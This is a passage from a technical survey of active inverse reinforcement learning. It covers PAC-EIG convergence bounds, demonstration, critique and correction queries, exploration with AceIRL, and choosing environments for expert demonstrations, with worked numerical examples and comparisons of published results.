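where τᵢ is the simulated answer and Eᵢ is the table for sample i.

The four sampled mud penalties in the policy-entropy example are 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. If the apprentice goes round, the samples form two groups, because going straight is better under the two smaller penalties and worse under the two larger ones. The average probability that the expert goes straight is about 0.91 for the smaller penalties and 0.06 for the larger ones. The score is 0.63 bits, compared with 0.66 for Reward-EIG. The difference is the information about the exact penalty within each group, which the apprentice doesn't need.

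Grouping can fail on a large grid. A 10×10 grid with five actions has 400 entries in its table, so a few hundred samples will mostly have different tables. Each group then contains a single sample, and the estimate is identical to the one for Reward-EIG. A learner that asks for a single action can avoid this by grouping samples only by the entries for the queried state. The guarantee still holds because the proof needs information about only one entry.

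### Why the learner can't get stuck

The proof by Bajgar and colleagues is easiest to follow with numbers. This example uses an 8×8 grid with four actions, β = 2, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. If the learner hasn't finished, there is more than a 10% chance that the apprentice's regret is at least 1.

A high regret means the apprentice makes a bad choice somewhere. If no action loses more than x, the total loss is at most x + 0.9x + 0.81x + …, which is 10x. A regret of 1 therefore requires an immediate regret of at least 0.1 in some state.

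That state may differ from one possible reward to another, but there are only 64 states, so at least one of them has a probability of at least 0.1/64, or about 0.16%, of being such a state. Three alternative actions are available there, so at least one of them, b, has a probability of about 0.05% or more of being better than the apprentice's action by at least 0.1.

There must also be a substantial chance that the apprentice is right. During learning, the apprentice takes whichever action is most likely to be the best, and with four actions this probability can't be less than 1/4. (It therefore doesn't maximise the average reward until learning is over.)

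So the learner has two live hypotheses about this state, and they predict different behaviour. If the apprentice's action is the best, the expert takes it at least as often as b. If b is better by 0.1 or more, the expert takes b at least e^0.2, or 1.22, times as often. Pinsker's inequality, which relates the difference between two probability distributions to information, turns this into a minimum gain from one answer:

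$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With the numbers above, the minimum is about 0.00000004 bits.

The total amount to learn is finite. In each of the 64 cells, the apprentice could take any of four actions, and the learner compares each with three alternatives. This gives 768 entries with three possible values, so the learner can gain at most 1,217 bits. Each question provides at least the minimum on average until the learner has a PAC policy, so the expected number of questions is at most

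$$\frac{4\ln(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

which is about 28 billion.

### A proof of convergence, not a budget

At one question a second, 28 billion questions would take about 900 years. The bound is loose, and Bajgar and colleagues don't claim otherwise. As β grows without limit, the bound falls only to about 930 million, although a perfect expert would need to answer just 64 questions, one for each cell.

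Even with the noisy expert, a much cruder learner would get a similar guarantee after about 470,000 questions, roughly 60,000 times fewer than the bound for PAC-EIG. It would ask about every cell 7,400 times and copy the action the expert took most often in that cell. The guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages.

The bound is so large because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. It assumes that the risk is spread evenly over all the states, that each answer gives the least possible information, and that the learner must settle every entry for every apprentice policy. The proof also does not use structure in the reward, so a grid with three unknown terrain types has the same bound as one with a separate unknown reward in every cell.

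The proof does rule out the failure in the jail, where a learner using action entropy keeps asking a question it can't learn anything from. A learner using PAC-EIG always has a useful question to ask until its policy is good enough. This guarantee depends on the learner's model being right, including the prior and β.

Doubling the number of states quadruples the bound, and halving ε very nearly quadruples it. Halving δ doubles it.

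### Was it the first guarantee for noisy experts?

Bajgar and colleagues describe their result as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. They don't cite the 2013 paper, which already gave a guarantee for an expert who makes mistakes. With two actions and no ties, a Boltzmann-rational expert fits the 2013 noise model, because its probability of choosing the worse action is below one half in each state. The claim is therefore too broad, but the two results differ in important ways.

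| | Melo and Lopes | Bajgar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A finite list that includes the true one | Any prior |
| Expert's mistakes | All wrong actions equally likely | Worse actions less likely (Boltzmann) |
| What the learner must know | An upper limit on the slip rate | The exact β |
| Condition on the task | Candidates must be 1-neighborly | None beyond finite states and actions |
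| What the learner achieves | The right candidate | Regret below ε |
| Growth of the limit | Logarithm of the number of candidates | Square of the number of states |

The most important advance is the change of goal from identifying the right candidate to finding a PAC policy. To identify the right candidate, the learner must determine the better action in every state, including those where two actions are nearly equal. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses the worse action almost half the time in such a state, which makes λ nearly zero and the 2013 limit very large. A PAC policy can get these states wrong because choosing the slightly worse action loses almost no reward. Of the two results, only the 2025 one can therefore handle ties and near-ties. It also works for continuous rewards, but it lacks the logarithmic growth that makes the 2013 limit usable.

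### Guarantees without a posterior

Other work proves guarantees without Bayes' rule, mostly for perfect experts. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, assume that the expert always takes the same optimal action in a state, so one visit reveals everything about the expert's behaviour there. Their learner doesn't know the dynamics, and it needs the remaining samples to learn where actions lead. If it samples every state and action equally, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as |S||A|/ε². Their active algorithm, TRAVEL, takes fewer samples of clearly inferior actions. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples. A perfect expert doesn't show how much worse the other actions are, so to transfer the reward to a new environment, Metelli and colleagues had to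 assume that every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour in the old environment would also be consistent with the expert's behaviour in the new one.

Their learner could sample any state at will, an assumption that Lindner and colleagues removed in 2022. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, then gave algorithms that need close to the theoretical minimum number of samples. But *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that finding the full set of consistent rewards takes at least one sample from every state, which is infeasible when there are very many states.

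Learning from noisy experts can have much better guarantees than the PAC-EIG bound if the reward has a simple structure. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, even if the learner doesn't choose the demonstrations. When actions have predictable effects, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Villin and colleagues extended the result in November 2026 to a learner that chooses the environments for the demonstrations.

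### The single-action comparison

In their 2025 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues compared the acquisition functions on random gridworlds where each question asked for one action. Every cell had its own unknown reward, and the agent could move in four directions or stay put, with a 10% chance of a random action instead. They ran each method for 150 questions on each of 16 grids.

One set of grids had β = 4, 10×10 cells and only two possible starting cells, so mistakes in much of each grid hardly mattered. Plain PAC-EIG gives a mistake in a remote corner the same weight as one at the start. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also tested a weighted version, which multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the apprentice's expected discounted number of visits to it. These weighted values add up to the apprentice's total regret.

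The weighted version reached zero regret by question 50, well ahead of the other methods. By then the learner also had a PAC policy with ε and δ both at 0.1. The theoretical bound for these settings is about 9 trillion questions. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so the improvement came from the weighting.

The weighted version performed best, but nobody has proved that it converges; the existing proof covers only plain PAC-EIG. The weighted version keeps the same threshold for each state, 0.01 in these experiments, so a hundred weighted regrets just below that threshold could add up to almost 1, about ten times the permitted regret.

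The other set had 8×8 cells, a less reliable expert with β = 2, and an equal chance of starting in any cell. Here PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG led to lower regret and less uncertainty about the reward than the older methods, except for ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. PAC-EIG had no clear advantage over Reward-EIG, probably because when the agent can start anywhere, most of what the learner finds out about the reward is useful for some decision.

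The test was small and used artificial grids, but it suggests that the choice among the better rules matters mainly when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task. Bajgar and colleagues included neither generalized binary search nor expected myopic gain. Omitting expected myopic gain matters more, because that rule already ignores states the agent is unlikely to reach and could have been the weighted version's closest competitor.

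## Asking for whole demonstrations or critiques instead of single actions

Most of the tests so far asked the expert for one action in one state. This is easy to simulate but can be awkward for a person. A driver adjusts the steering many times a second, partly in response to what the car has just done, and would struggle to name the right adjustment for a single frame from the middle of a lane change. Bajgar and colleagues argue that driving for a while in a simulator is more natural than labeling a large collection of unrelated snapshots.

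The learner can ask for a whole demonstration by choosing a starting state. It puts the simulator in that state, and the expert takes over until the episode ends or reaches a step limit. A single-action question is a demonstration of length one. Longer demonstrations are harder to score because they contain many actions that partly repeat one another.

### What each further action adds

By the chain rule of information theory, the information in a demonstration is a sum with one term for each action:

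$$I(\tau; r \mid s_0) = \sum_{t} I(A_t; r \mid s_0, A_0, s_1, A_1, \dots, s_t)$$

Here τ is the demonstration that starts in s₀, r is the reward, and A_t is the expert's action at step t. Each term counts only what its action adds to the earlier ones. The states have no terms of their own because the learner already knows the dynamics.

Suppose a route passes four forks that all depend on the penalty for mud, and the two paths at each fork rejoin before the next. As before, the penalty is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the better path is better by 1, and β = 2. The expert's choice at the first fork gives 0.47 bits. On average, the second choice adds 0.21 bits, the third 0.13 and the fourth 0.07, for a total of about 0.89. Scoring each fork separately and adding the scores would give 1.89 bits, more than the 1 bit there is to learn about mud.

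This error can lead the learner to ask for the wrong demonstration. Suppose it is as unsure about water as about mud, and another route passes one fork that depends on mud and one that depends on water. The two choices give separate information, so this route gives 0.95 bits and is the better one to request. A learner that sums the scores of single states would instead request the route with four mud forks. The action-entropy score of Kweon and colleagues, which fails in the jail, is also such a sum.

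The Reward-EIG estimate avoids the double counting by multiplying the probabilities of all the actions in a simulated demonstration under each sampled reward before averaging across the rewards. Averaging first would treat the four choices about mud as unrelated facts. The PAC-EIG formula in the 2025 paper does average first within each group of samples, so it underrates demonstrations whose actions overlap.

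A demonstration gives at least as much information as its first action, so the guarantee for PAC-EIG carries over. The guarantee doesn't get stronger, because an episode might end after one step. The learner also controls only the first state, so a demonstration that starts beside the lava may contain one revealing choice followed by many steps over ordinary ground that reveal little.

### How much a demonstration is worth

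Bajgar and colleagues (2025) tested demonstrations of at most five steps on 16 random 8×8 grids, with a fairly unreliable expert (β = 2). They compared their information-based rules with action entropy and with random starting cells. Reward-EIG and the regret-based rule performed about equally well, and both led to lower regret and less uncertainty about the reward than action entropy did. The test didn't include ActiveVaR.

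In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues used starting-state queries in Lunar Lander, which has too many states to score them all. So the learner chose each start from 100 states sampled from the expert's flights, and the expert then flew for ten steps. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both clearly beat random choice. Sampling the candidates from expert flights keeps them realistic, but it means the learner can't ask about situations the expert never got into.

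In their workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared whole demonstrations, which averaged 8.8 actions, with separately labelled actions. On random 7×7 grids, the learner made much more progress from a demonstration than from one labelled action. But it learned even more when it could choose about as many separate states to have labelled as a demonstration had actions. The chain rule would suggest this result, since a learner that picks every state can avoid repetition. On the terrain grid, one labelled action was nearly as good as a demonstration, because almost all the information was in a few cells.

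So a demonstration is more useful than one label but less useful than eight or nine well-chosen ones. Demonstrations are clearly better for driving, where a person may produce eight actions in about a second, but separate labels may be better for tasks with slow, deliberate decisions.

### Marking the good and bad parts

In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum have the robot show a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a person mark where it turns from good to bad or back again. They treat each action in a good segment as one of the best available in its state, and each action in a bad segment as worse than the best. Two marks on an eight-step trajectory therefore label all eight steps.

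The person only has to recognise good behaviour, which helps if they don't understand the robot's controls or aren't there to demonstrate. Cui and Niekum imagine a robot that runs into trouble and contacts a remote call centre.

They call their method ARC, for "Active Reward learning from Critiques". It updates the reward posterior with P(a | s, r), the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose the action:

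$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,r) = P(a \mid s,r), \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s,a,r) = 1 - P(a \mid s,r)$$

The likelihood of a whole critique is the product of these probabilities over all the steps. If the robot goes straight at the fork and the person marks it bad, the likelihood is 0.12 if mud costs 1 and 0.88 if it costs 3. The learner's belief that mud costs 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.88, exactly as if the expert had gone round.

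With more than two actions, a label is less informative than a demonstrated action. Suppose four actions are equally likely to be the best, and the person makes no mistakes. Naming the best action gives 2 bits, but calling one of them good or bad gives 0.81 bits on average.

The formula also handles ties badly. The probabilities of "good" must add up to 1 across the actions in a state, so two equally good actions can each have a probability of at most 0.5, even though a careful critic would mark both as good every time.

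### Choosing what to show

With four actions, there are 65,536 possible eight-step sequences from each starting state, which is too many to score. Building a trajectory greedily, one action at a time, can make the robot wander back and forth in a way that people find hard to judge. ARC uses a compromise:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior, and generate candidate trajectories from the optimal policy for each one.
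2. For the first action in a candidate, compute how far the posterior would move if the person called it good and if the person called it bad. Average the two shifts, weighted by the probability of each label.
3. Add the action to the evidence with its expected label, and score the next action in the same way.
4. Add up the scores, multiplying by a further 0.9 at each step.
5. Show the person the candidate with the highest total.

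Every candidate follows one consistent goal, which makes it easier to judge. Step 3 also avoids most of the double counting, because the program scores each action after accounting for the earlier ones. But it assumes a single label for each earlier action when it should average over both possible labels. If a trajectory passes three of the mud forks above, the third adds 0.13 bits on average, but only 0.04 bits in the more likely case where the first two labels agree. ARC therefore underrates the later steps. Cui and Niekum added a factor of 0.9 because later scores depend on more assumptions, and this lowers those scores further.

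### Fewer marks, but slow questions

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 8×8 grids with between 8 and 48 features, using 100 random grids for each number of features. In each round, ARC showed a simulated person one trajectory of at most eight steps. A learner using policy entropy asked instead for one demonstrated action in each of eight separate states. The simulated person never made a mistake.

Policy entropy was ahead of ARC after four rounds, as Cui and Niekum had expected, because a demonstrated action is usually more informative than a label. After 12 rounds the two were close, and ARC was ahead on the grids with fewer features. When they measured progress against the person's effort, ARC did better throughout, since a typical trajectory needed only two or three segments.

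That second comparison depends on how they counted effort. They counted one mark on a trajectory as the same effort as one demonstrated action, but a person has to watch all eight steps to place two marks. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that critiques save people time.

In a second simulated task, a robot learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table. ARC did better than policy entropy and random trajectories after about five rounds. Under one of the four reward functions, some states had several equally good actions. The policy-entropy learner received a demonstration of only one of these actions, whereas ARC could show several and have them all marked good.

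Brown and colleagues compared ARC with a critique version of ActiveVaR later in 2018. Their learner finds the state with the highest Value-at-Risk, follows its current policy from there for eight steps, and asks the person to critique the result. On 8×8 grids with 48 features, ARC learned more from each critique, but it was far slower:

| Method | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| Random starting state | 0.0015 seconds |
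| ActiveVaR | 0.0101 seconds |
| ARC | 865.7 seconds |

ARC took more than 14 minutes per round, about 86,000 times as long as ActiveVaR. Brown and colleagues report a difference of three orders of magnitude, but their timings give nearly five. The timings probably leave out sampling the posterior after each answer. The random method also needs the posterior to work out its current policy, and its reported 0.0015 seconds is too short to compute it. If so, the ratio between total waiting times would be smaller, but a person would still wait a long time for ARC's next question.

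ARC is slow because it samples a new posterior for each possible label of each action in every candidate trajectory, and each sampling step involves solving a planning problem. An eight-step trajectory has only 256 possible sets of labels, so a program could instead score them all with one set of sampled rewards, much as Bajgar and colleagues score demonstrations. Neither 2018 paper tried this, so the comparison is stronger evidence against ARC's way of computing information gain than against information gain itself.

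### When the agent has to travel

A robot in a building can't jump to the state it wants to ask about, and it may not know the way there. Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL, their 2022 exploration algorithm, for this problem. The agent knows neither the reward nor the dynamics, and the expert recommends an action in each state the agent reaches.

An agent that doesn't know the environment's dynamics can easily misread the expert's advice. In one example, four paths lead to different objects. The expert may prefer the treasure to the carrot but still recommend another path, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The agent has to explore the paths to interpret the advice.

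AceIRL doesn't use a reward posterior. For each action a in state s at step h, it computes a limit on how far its estimate of the reward could be from the truth:

$$C_h(s,a) = (H-h)\,R_{\max}\,\min\left(1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right)$$

Here H is the length of an episode, R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, and ℓ is a term that grows slowly with n. Once n is large enough for the limit to start falling, quadrupling n roughly halves the limit.

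A simple way to explore is to treat this uncertainty as a reward and plan the route that collects the most of it. Lindner and colleagues call this AceIRL Greedy. It doesn't account for how much the planned visits will reduce the uncertainty, and it spends time on routes that can't be part of a good policy. The full algorithm predicts the uncertainty that will remain after the next batch of episodes, and counts it only along policies that might still be optimal.

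Lindner and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples AceIRL needs grows no faster than the number needed by a learner that can jump to any state and samples every state and action evenly. In practice, having to travel between states meant that many more samples were needed. The table gives the average number of samples needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst.

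| Environment | TRAVEL (can jump to any state) | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In the first two environments, AceIRL needed seven to ten times as many samples as TRAVEL, the 2021 algorithm by Metelli and colleagues. AceIRL still needed far fewer samples than random exploration, which rarely reaches the end of a long path. On the small gridworld, random movement soon reaches every cell, and planning the exploration made no difference.

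For the Four Paths and Double Chain results, the agent revised its plan every 50 episodes. When it did so only every 200 episodes, AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, little better than random exploration.

### Correcting the robot's plan

People can also teach a robot by adjusting its planned path. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying coffee. The robot doesn't know whether its user minds the coffee passing over a laptop or a table, so it shows the path it plans to take, and the user pushes that path somewhere better.

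The reward is a weighted sum of features φ, such as closeness to the laptop, and the robot has to learn the weights θ. Earlier methods changed the weights by a fixed fraction of the difference in features between the corrected path and the planned one. Losey and O'Malley replace the fixed fraction with a matrix K from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements:

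$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\,\big[\phi(\text{corrected path}) - \phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

The filter also tracks a covariance matrix P, which measures how uncertain each weight is. It therefore provides an approximate reward posterior in the form of a normal distribution. A correction changes the covariance to

$$P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)(P + M)$$

where I is the identity matrix, M allows for small changes in what the user wants, and H (not the episode length here) measures how much the features of the best path change when the weights change.

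The new covariance doesn't depend on what the user does, so the robot can compute it in advance for every available starting position and table layout, and choose the combination that leaves the least uncertainty. For a single weight with a variance of 1, measurement noise of 1 and no change in preferences, one correction cuts the variance to 0.2 if H is 2, but leaves it at 1 if the laptop is so far from the path that H is 0. The robot therefore favours situations in which its path runs close to the things it is unsure about.

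Losey and O'Malley tested this in 48 simulated situations. Their simulated user moved only the worst point on each path, which breaks the filter's assumption that errors are random and unbiased. The filter still learned faster than the fixed-fraction rule. Choosing the situations helped most when the robot already knew one preference well and was unsure of the other. But the evidence for active choice is weak because it comes from one run under each of two starting conditions, with the same true preferences in both.

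The filter assumes the user is aiming for the ideal path. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that a correction is better than what it replaced. They tested this on 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm's motion. Comparing the corrected and planned motions point by point worked well for inferring where the person wanted the arm to go.

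The timing of people's interventions was also informative. A model could predict the time left before a correction to within about a second on average by assuming that the robot's motion got steadily worse until the person intervened. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't let the robot choose its situations, but their result suggests that a learner ignores useful evidence if it uses only the corrected path, as the Kalman filter does.

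### What each kind of question asks of the person

The limits in this table assume five actions per state.

| Kind of question | What the person does | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Names the best action in one state | One action, worth at most 2.3 bits |
| Demonstration | Performs the task from a chosen start | Every action on the way, worth at most 11.6 bits for five steps |
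| Critique | Marks the good and bad parts of a trajectory | A label for every step, worth at most 8 bits for eight steps |
| Advice during exploration | Recommends an action wherever the agent goes | One action per state visited, as well as evidence about the dynamics |
| Correction | Improves the robot's planned path | A path that is better than the plan, though perhaps not the best |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | One choice, worth at most 1 bit |

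Real answers give much less than these limits, because actions overlap and people make mistakes.

Comparing two trajectories requires the least from the person. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons for active reward learning in 2017, with a program that generates both trajectories. Bajgar and colleagues consider them a useful alternative when people find it hard to give good demonstrations, although each answer usually provides less information. Cui and Niekum object that the two trajectories may go wrong in different places. If one cuts through the lava and the other misses the goal, the person can still pick the less bad one, but the learner doesn't find out where either one went wrong.

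## Choosing the environment in which the expert demonstrates

A learner that asks every possible question in one environment can still settle on the wrong reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour there. It can often tell them apart by changing the dynamics, for example by moving a wall, locking a door or making the floor more slippery, and having the expert do the same task again. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues tested a rule for choosing which environment to use next. On a set of 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by this rule taught the learner as much as 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn.

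### What one environment can't reveal

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B. In each room the agent can stay or go through the door to the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. Here are two rewards the expert might have:

| Action | Reward for being in B | Reward for going to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −10 |

In room A, the optimal Q-values are 8.1 for staying and 9 for going, whichever reward is true. In room B, staying is worth 10 and going 8.1 if the expert likes being in B. If the expert likes going to B, staying is worth 0 and going −1.9. The difference is 1.9 in both cases, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between Q-values. The expert therefore chooses each action, including the mistaken ones, with the same probability under both rewards. However many demonstrations the learner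 sees, it must rely on its prior to choose between the two rewards.

This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

Every Q-value in state s then drops by Φ(s), so the gaps stay the same. In the example, Φ is 0 for A and 10 for B. Since there is one free number for each state, a grid of 100 cells with five actions has 500 unknown rewards, and 100 dimensions of that uncertainty are invisible. (If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the cell, it can rule out most of these alternatives in advance.)

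Now suppose the door is locked, so an agent that tries to leave A stays there, and the expert starts in A. If the expert is rewarded for being in B, neither action earns anything, and it picks each half the time. If the expert gets 9 for the act of going, it tries the door at almost every step, so a few steps are enough to tell the two rewards apart.

Unreachable states are the other source of differences that demonstrations cannot reveal. If a wall surrounds the only patch of water, no demonstration can show how bad water is until the learner opens a gap in the wall.

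Changing the environment also helps distinguish rewards that are merely hard to tell apart. At the fork from the first section, a faultless expert's choice shows only whether the penalty for mud is above or below 1.98. This threshold rises with the length of the detour, from 1.09 with two ordinary cells to 1.98 with three and 2.78 with four. A learner that can move walls can therefore narrow down the penalty by varying that length.

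### Binary search over tasks

*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, by Zhang and Parkes, gives an early version of the idea. Someone wants to influence an agent's decisions but can't ask about its preferences, such as an online retailer who wants customers to write reviews. The retailer can make limited changes to the environment and learn from how customers respond. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the learner chooses several environments to resolve the ambiguity in the reward.

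In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) worked out how much of the reward a learner can identify by choosing the environment. They split the reward into a known part for the task at hand, such as parking, and a part that stays the same in every task, such as a driver's courtesy to pedestrians, which the learner has to find. They proved that two candidates for the constant part lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task only if they differ by the same amount in every state, which can't affect any decision.

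Their learner chooses tasks by binary search. It uses an environment where the expert can either stay in a state forever or move permanently to a reference state with a reward of zero, and it adds a known bonus to the reward of every other state. The expert stays in a state only if the state's unknown reward plus the bonus is at least zero, and leaves only if that sum is at most zero.

Suppose a state's true reward is −0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. The expert leaves with a bonus of 0, stays with 0.5, leaves with 0.25, and stays with 0.375. After these four tasks, the learner knows that the reward is between −0.375 and −0.25. Each task tests all the states at once, so seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

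The count is so low partly because each demonstration shows what a faultless expert does from every starting state, and the learner can design any task it likes. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complex proof works when the learner can change only the environment and can't add bonuses.

They also studied a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It keeps an ellipsoid (an oval region in as many dimensions as there are unknowns) that contains every reward still possible, and acts as if the reward at the centre were the true one. If its policy loses more than ε, the human demonstrates a better one. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits the smallest new ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknowns, the number of such mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), however many tasks arrive. The learner may never identify the reward. For example, if the same task keeps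 coming up, it learns nothing more after the first demonstration, but it also makes no more mistakes.

### Choosing by regret or by entropy

Real learners usually have a limited set of environments and an imperfect expert. For this case, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner expects its own policy to do worst:

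$$T_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{T}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\big[V^*_{r,T} - V^{\pi}_{r,T}\big]$$

For each environment T, the learner finds the policy π that does best on average over the reward posterior. It then computes the policy's expected regret, which is the average gap between the optimal return V* and the policy's return V^π. The learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where this regret is highest. If the highest regret is zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set, and the learner can stop.

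The table applies this rule to the fork with detours of three lengths. The penalty for mud is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and β = 2.

| Ordinary cells on the detour | Penalty at which the paths are equal | Expected regret | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.045 | 0.29 bits |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 2.78 | 0.11 | 0.33 bits |

Regret and information gain both favour three cells, because each possible penalty then makes one of the paths clearly better.

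Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the rule on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. When the maze stayed fixed, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. The learner also failed to find every goal with random mazes, some of which had no route to any goal. These examples were meant to illustrate how the rule works, so they are weaker evidence of how much it helps.

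A larger test used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. The learner fitted a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and treated these estimates as equally likely, in place of a posterior. It chose 5 of 20 environments (10 in the maze), saw 50 demonstrations in total, and was then tested in ten new environments. Scores were normalized so that a random policy scored 0 and the expert 100.

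| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by regret was clearly better than choosing them at random in the maze and probably better for Swimmer. The differences for the other two robots are within the margin of error. For the robots, much of the improvement came from seeing several environments. The Swimmer results are also weak evidence for the value of learning a reward, since behaviour cloning, which does not learn one, scored 130 there.

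According to Villin and colleagues' summary, *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) picks the environment where the expert's behaviour has the highest entropy. With a faultless expert and deterministic dynamics, this is the same as maximising the expected information gain, because only the learner's uncertainty about the reward makes the behaviour unpredictable. A Boltzmann-rational expert also acts partly at random, which is why action entropy failed in the jail example.

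### Information as curvature

Villin and colleagues seek a rule with a guarantee. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The learner has a finite set of environments and tries to find weights that give low regret even in the worst of them.

Their expert is nearly Boltzmann-rational, except that the Q-values account for the expert's own randomness at later steps, where the usual formula assumes optimal actions. The measure of regret also includes a bonus for randomness, so an expert who behaves this way has zero regret.

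Let V*_P(θ) be the best value anyone can achieve in environment P if the weights are θ. The information that P provides is the matrix of second derivatives of this value, or its curvature:

$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$$

The first derivative with respect to a weight is the amount of that feature the expert collects on average. The second derivative, or curvature, is therefore how fast the expert's behaviour changes when the weight changes. If a small change in the weight for lava sends the expert down a different path, we can learn a lot about that weight from the path the expert takes. If the behaviour doesn't change, the curvature is zero and demonstrations in that environment give no information about the weight. Potential shaping and unreachable states both give directions of zero curvature.

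For a choice between two actions, the curvature with respect to the gap between them is βp(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert picks the better action. With β = 2, this is 0.5 if the actions are equally good, 0.21 if the gap is 1, and 0.00009 if the gap is 5. The most informative environments present the expert with close decisions.

After k demonstrations, the learner adds up the information from the environments it has used, which gives a total 𝓗_k. It also computes its best estimate of the weights, θ_k. Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

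$$(\theta - \theta_k)^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, (\theta - \theta_k) \le c_k^2$$

where c_k sets the overall size. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has a lot of information and wide where it has little.

The method does not compute a reward posterior, but its confidence ellipsoid has the same shape as the contours of a normal distribution that such a posterior usually approaches with enough data. This distribution is centred near θ_k, and its covariance is the inverse of β𝓗_k. The ellipsoid is guaranteed to contain the true reward, but it does not show how probable each reward is, as the normal distribution does. The guarantee also makes the ellipsoid much larger. With 80 weights to learn and 100 demonstrations in deterministic environments, it is about 20 times as wide as the region that contains 95% of the normal distribution.

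### The gain of an environment

The learner could ask for a demonstration wherever the curvature is highest, but then it might keep collecting information it already has. Villin and colleagues instead compare what an environment offers with what the learner knows:

$$g_k(P) = \big\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\|_2$$

This gain is the largest ratio, over all combinations of weights, of the information P would add to the information the learner already has.

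Suppose there are just two weights, and the learner has 10 units of information about mud and 0.5 about lava. A demonstration on a muddy board would add 2 units about mud and 0.1 about lava, so both ratios of new to existing information are 0.2, and the gain is 0.2. A demonstration on a board with lava would add 0.1 about mud and 0.3 about lava, so the ratios are 0.01 and 0.6, and the gain is 0.6. The learner picks the board with lava, although a demonstration there adds far less information in total. After four demonstrations on that board, the learner has enough information about lava that the muddy board has the higher gain.

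In their experiments, Villin and colleagues mostly use a variant of the score that takes every direction into account, log det(I + 𝓗_k^{−1/2} 𝓗_P 𝓗_k^{−1/2}). If the posterior were normal, its entropy would fall by exactly half this amount after one more demonstration. The variant therefore approximates Reward-EIG, with each query being an environment.

A high gain also warns of high regret. Near the optimum, a small error in a weight loses an amount of return proportional to the square of the error times the curvature. The square of the error is at most c_k² divided by the information so far. So the regret in environment P is at most about

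$$c_k^2 \times \frac{\mathcal{H}_P}{\mathcal{H}_k} = c_k^2\, g_k(P)$$

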